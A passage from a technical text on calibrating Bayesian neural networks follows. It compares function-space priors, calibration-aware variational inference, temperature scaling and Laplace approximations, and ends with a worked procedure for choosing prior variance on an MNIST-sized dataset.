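People usually know more about plausible predictions than about plausible weights, so a function-space prior starts from the predictions. Fortuin's review describes one method, which is to choose a Gaussian process that produces sensible functions, adjust the distribution of the weights until networks drawn from it resemble the process, and use the result as the prior. Other methods compare the network's posterior with the Gaussian process directly. This needs care because the two kinds of prior do not cover the same functions, which makes the KL divergence between them infinite. Noise-contrastive priors instead specify that predictions should be uncertain on inputs unlike the training data, which addresses the weakness of weight-space priors most directly.

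Noci and colleagues suggest the simplest version, which sets only the size of the logits. In the small fully connected MNIST network, a logit's prior standard deviation is about $500\,\sigma^3$, so a standard deviation of 1 requires $\sigma = 0.126$, a prior variance of 0.016. This choice ensures reasonable confidence before training and gives a sensible centre for a search over $\sigma$, but it does not guarantee calibration after training.

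Another approach adds calibration to the training objective. Huang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning*, extend mean-field variational inference by choosing the distribution $q$ over the weights that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\left[-\log p(D \mid w) + a\,C(w)\right] + b\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

Here $C(w)$ is a smooth estimate of the calibration error on the training data, and $a$ and $b$ are adjustable weights. On a text classification task with a convolutional network, the combined method lowered the ECE by more than two percentage points compared with adding the same penalty to an ordinary network, and accuracy changed only slightly. A ResNet fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 also had its lowest ECE with the combined method.

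The experiments do not show how to choose the prior's width, because its standard deviation was fixed at 0.05 for text and 0.001 for images. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, the calibration penalty is smallest when the network's confidence is 1, so it encourages the overconfidence it should prevent. The penalty also measures the calibration of each sampled network separately, although the average prediction of calibrated networks that disagree tends to be underconfident.

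### What temperature scaling can and cannot do

Temperature scaling fits only the number $\tau$ that divides the logits, by minimising the NLL on held-out data. At the best value, the average logit of the correct class equals the average logit that the network expects under its own probabilities:

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i\sum_k p_\tau(k \mid x_i)\,z_{i,k}$$

If a two-class network has a logit of size 4 on every image and is right 90 per cent of the time, dividing the logits by $\tau = 4/\log 9 = 1.82$ lowers its confidence from 0.98 to 0.90. Fitting $\tau$ takes a fraction of a second, whereas a search over priors needs a full training run for each value.

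Fitting $\tau$ on a validation set is sufficient when the network's accuracy is satisfactory, future data resemble the validation data, and the validation set contains enough errors to fit $\tau$. This does not require a Bayesian model, and it can also correct an underconfident Bayesian average when applied to the logarithms of the averaged probabilities. But one number cannot shift confidence from some inputs to others, so it fails where uncertainty should vary with distance from the data.

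Kristiadi and colleagues' results for a LeNet trained on MNIST show the difference. The table gives the average confidence, in per cent:

| Test images | MAP estimate | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers (KFAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 92.9 |
| Handwritten letters | 82.3 | 87.6 | 70.2 | 58.7 |
| Clothing | 66.3 | 75.2 | 56.0 | 39.9 |
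| Noise, multiplied by 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 55.6 |

The network was slightly underconfident on digits, so temperature scaling raised its confidence, including on letters and clothing, which it could not classify correctly. The Laplace approximations lowered its confidence on letters and clothing. The all-layer version lowered it most, though its 92.9 per cent confidence on ordinary digits was probably too low. The last-layer version remained certain about the scaled noise. The theorem does not rule this out because it covers only two classes, though the last-layer version did work well on scaled noise for CIFAR-10.

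### A worked procedure for 60,000 images

Take the small fully connected network, without normalisation layers or data augmentation, and set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 images for validation. Training then uses 50,000 images, and with a mean loss and a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ the prior variance is $1/(50{,}000\,\lambda)$:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Prior variance | Prior standard deviation | Prior standard deviation of a logit |
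|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 10 | 3.2 | 16,000 |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 16 |
| 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

1. Train three networks from different random starts at each $\lambda$, and one set with $\lambda = 0$ as a reference. Use gradient descent, or Adam with the penalty inside the loss. AdamW would imply a different prior. Continue until the penalised loss stops falling, since early stopping adds regularisation of its own.

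2. Split the validation images into two halves. On one half, record accuracy, NLL, ECE and the Brier score for every network. On the other half, fit $\tau$, and then record the same scores again for the rescaled network on the first half.

3. Choose $\lambda$ by NLL, using the rescaled scores if the final system will include temperature scaling. With 5,000 images and an error rate of 1.8 per cent, the standard error of the accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points, and differences in ECE below about 0.002 are also likely to be noise. If several values tie, prefer the one with the better NLL in all three starts. If the best value is at the end of the grid, extend the grid. Otherwise add two or three values around it.

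4. For a Bayesian average, repeat the search over the variances in the table with the chosen inference method at $T=1$, and score the averaged probabilities. Begin near a variance of 0.01 to 0.1, where networks drawn from the prior are not all certain. Very wide priors also make HMC slow. Check that chains with different starting points give the same predictions before comparing variances.

5. Compute $\|w_*\|^2/\gamma$ for each layer as an independent check. If these values differ from the chosen variance by more than a factor of ten, or differ that much between layers, test a separate variance for each layer.

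6. Test the chosen model on rotated digits, noisy digits and images of clothing. If its confidence stays high where its accuracy collapses, a new $\tau$ will not help. Fit a Laplace approximation, choose its variance with some unfamiliar images in the validation set, and confirm that the ECE on ordinary digits has not risen.

7. Use the test set once, for the final model. When retraining on all 60,000 images, keep the prior variance and multiply $\lambda$ by 5/6. Retraining leaves no held-out images for fitting $\tau$, so a network that depends on temperature scaling should keep its 50,000 training images.
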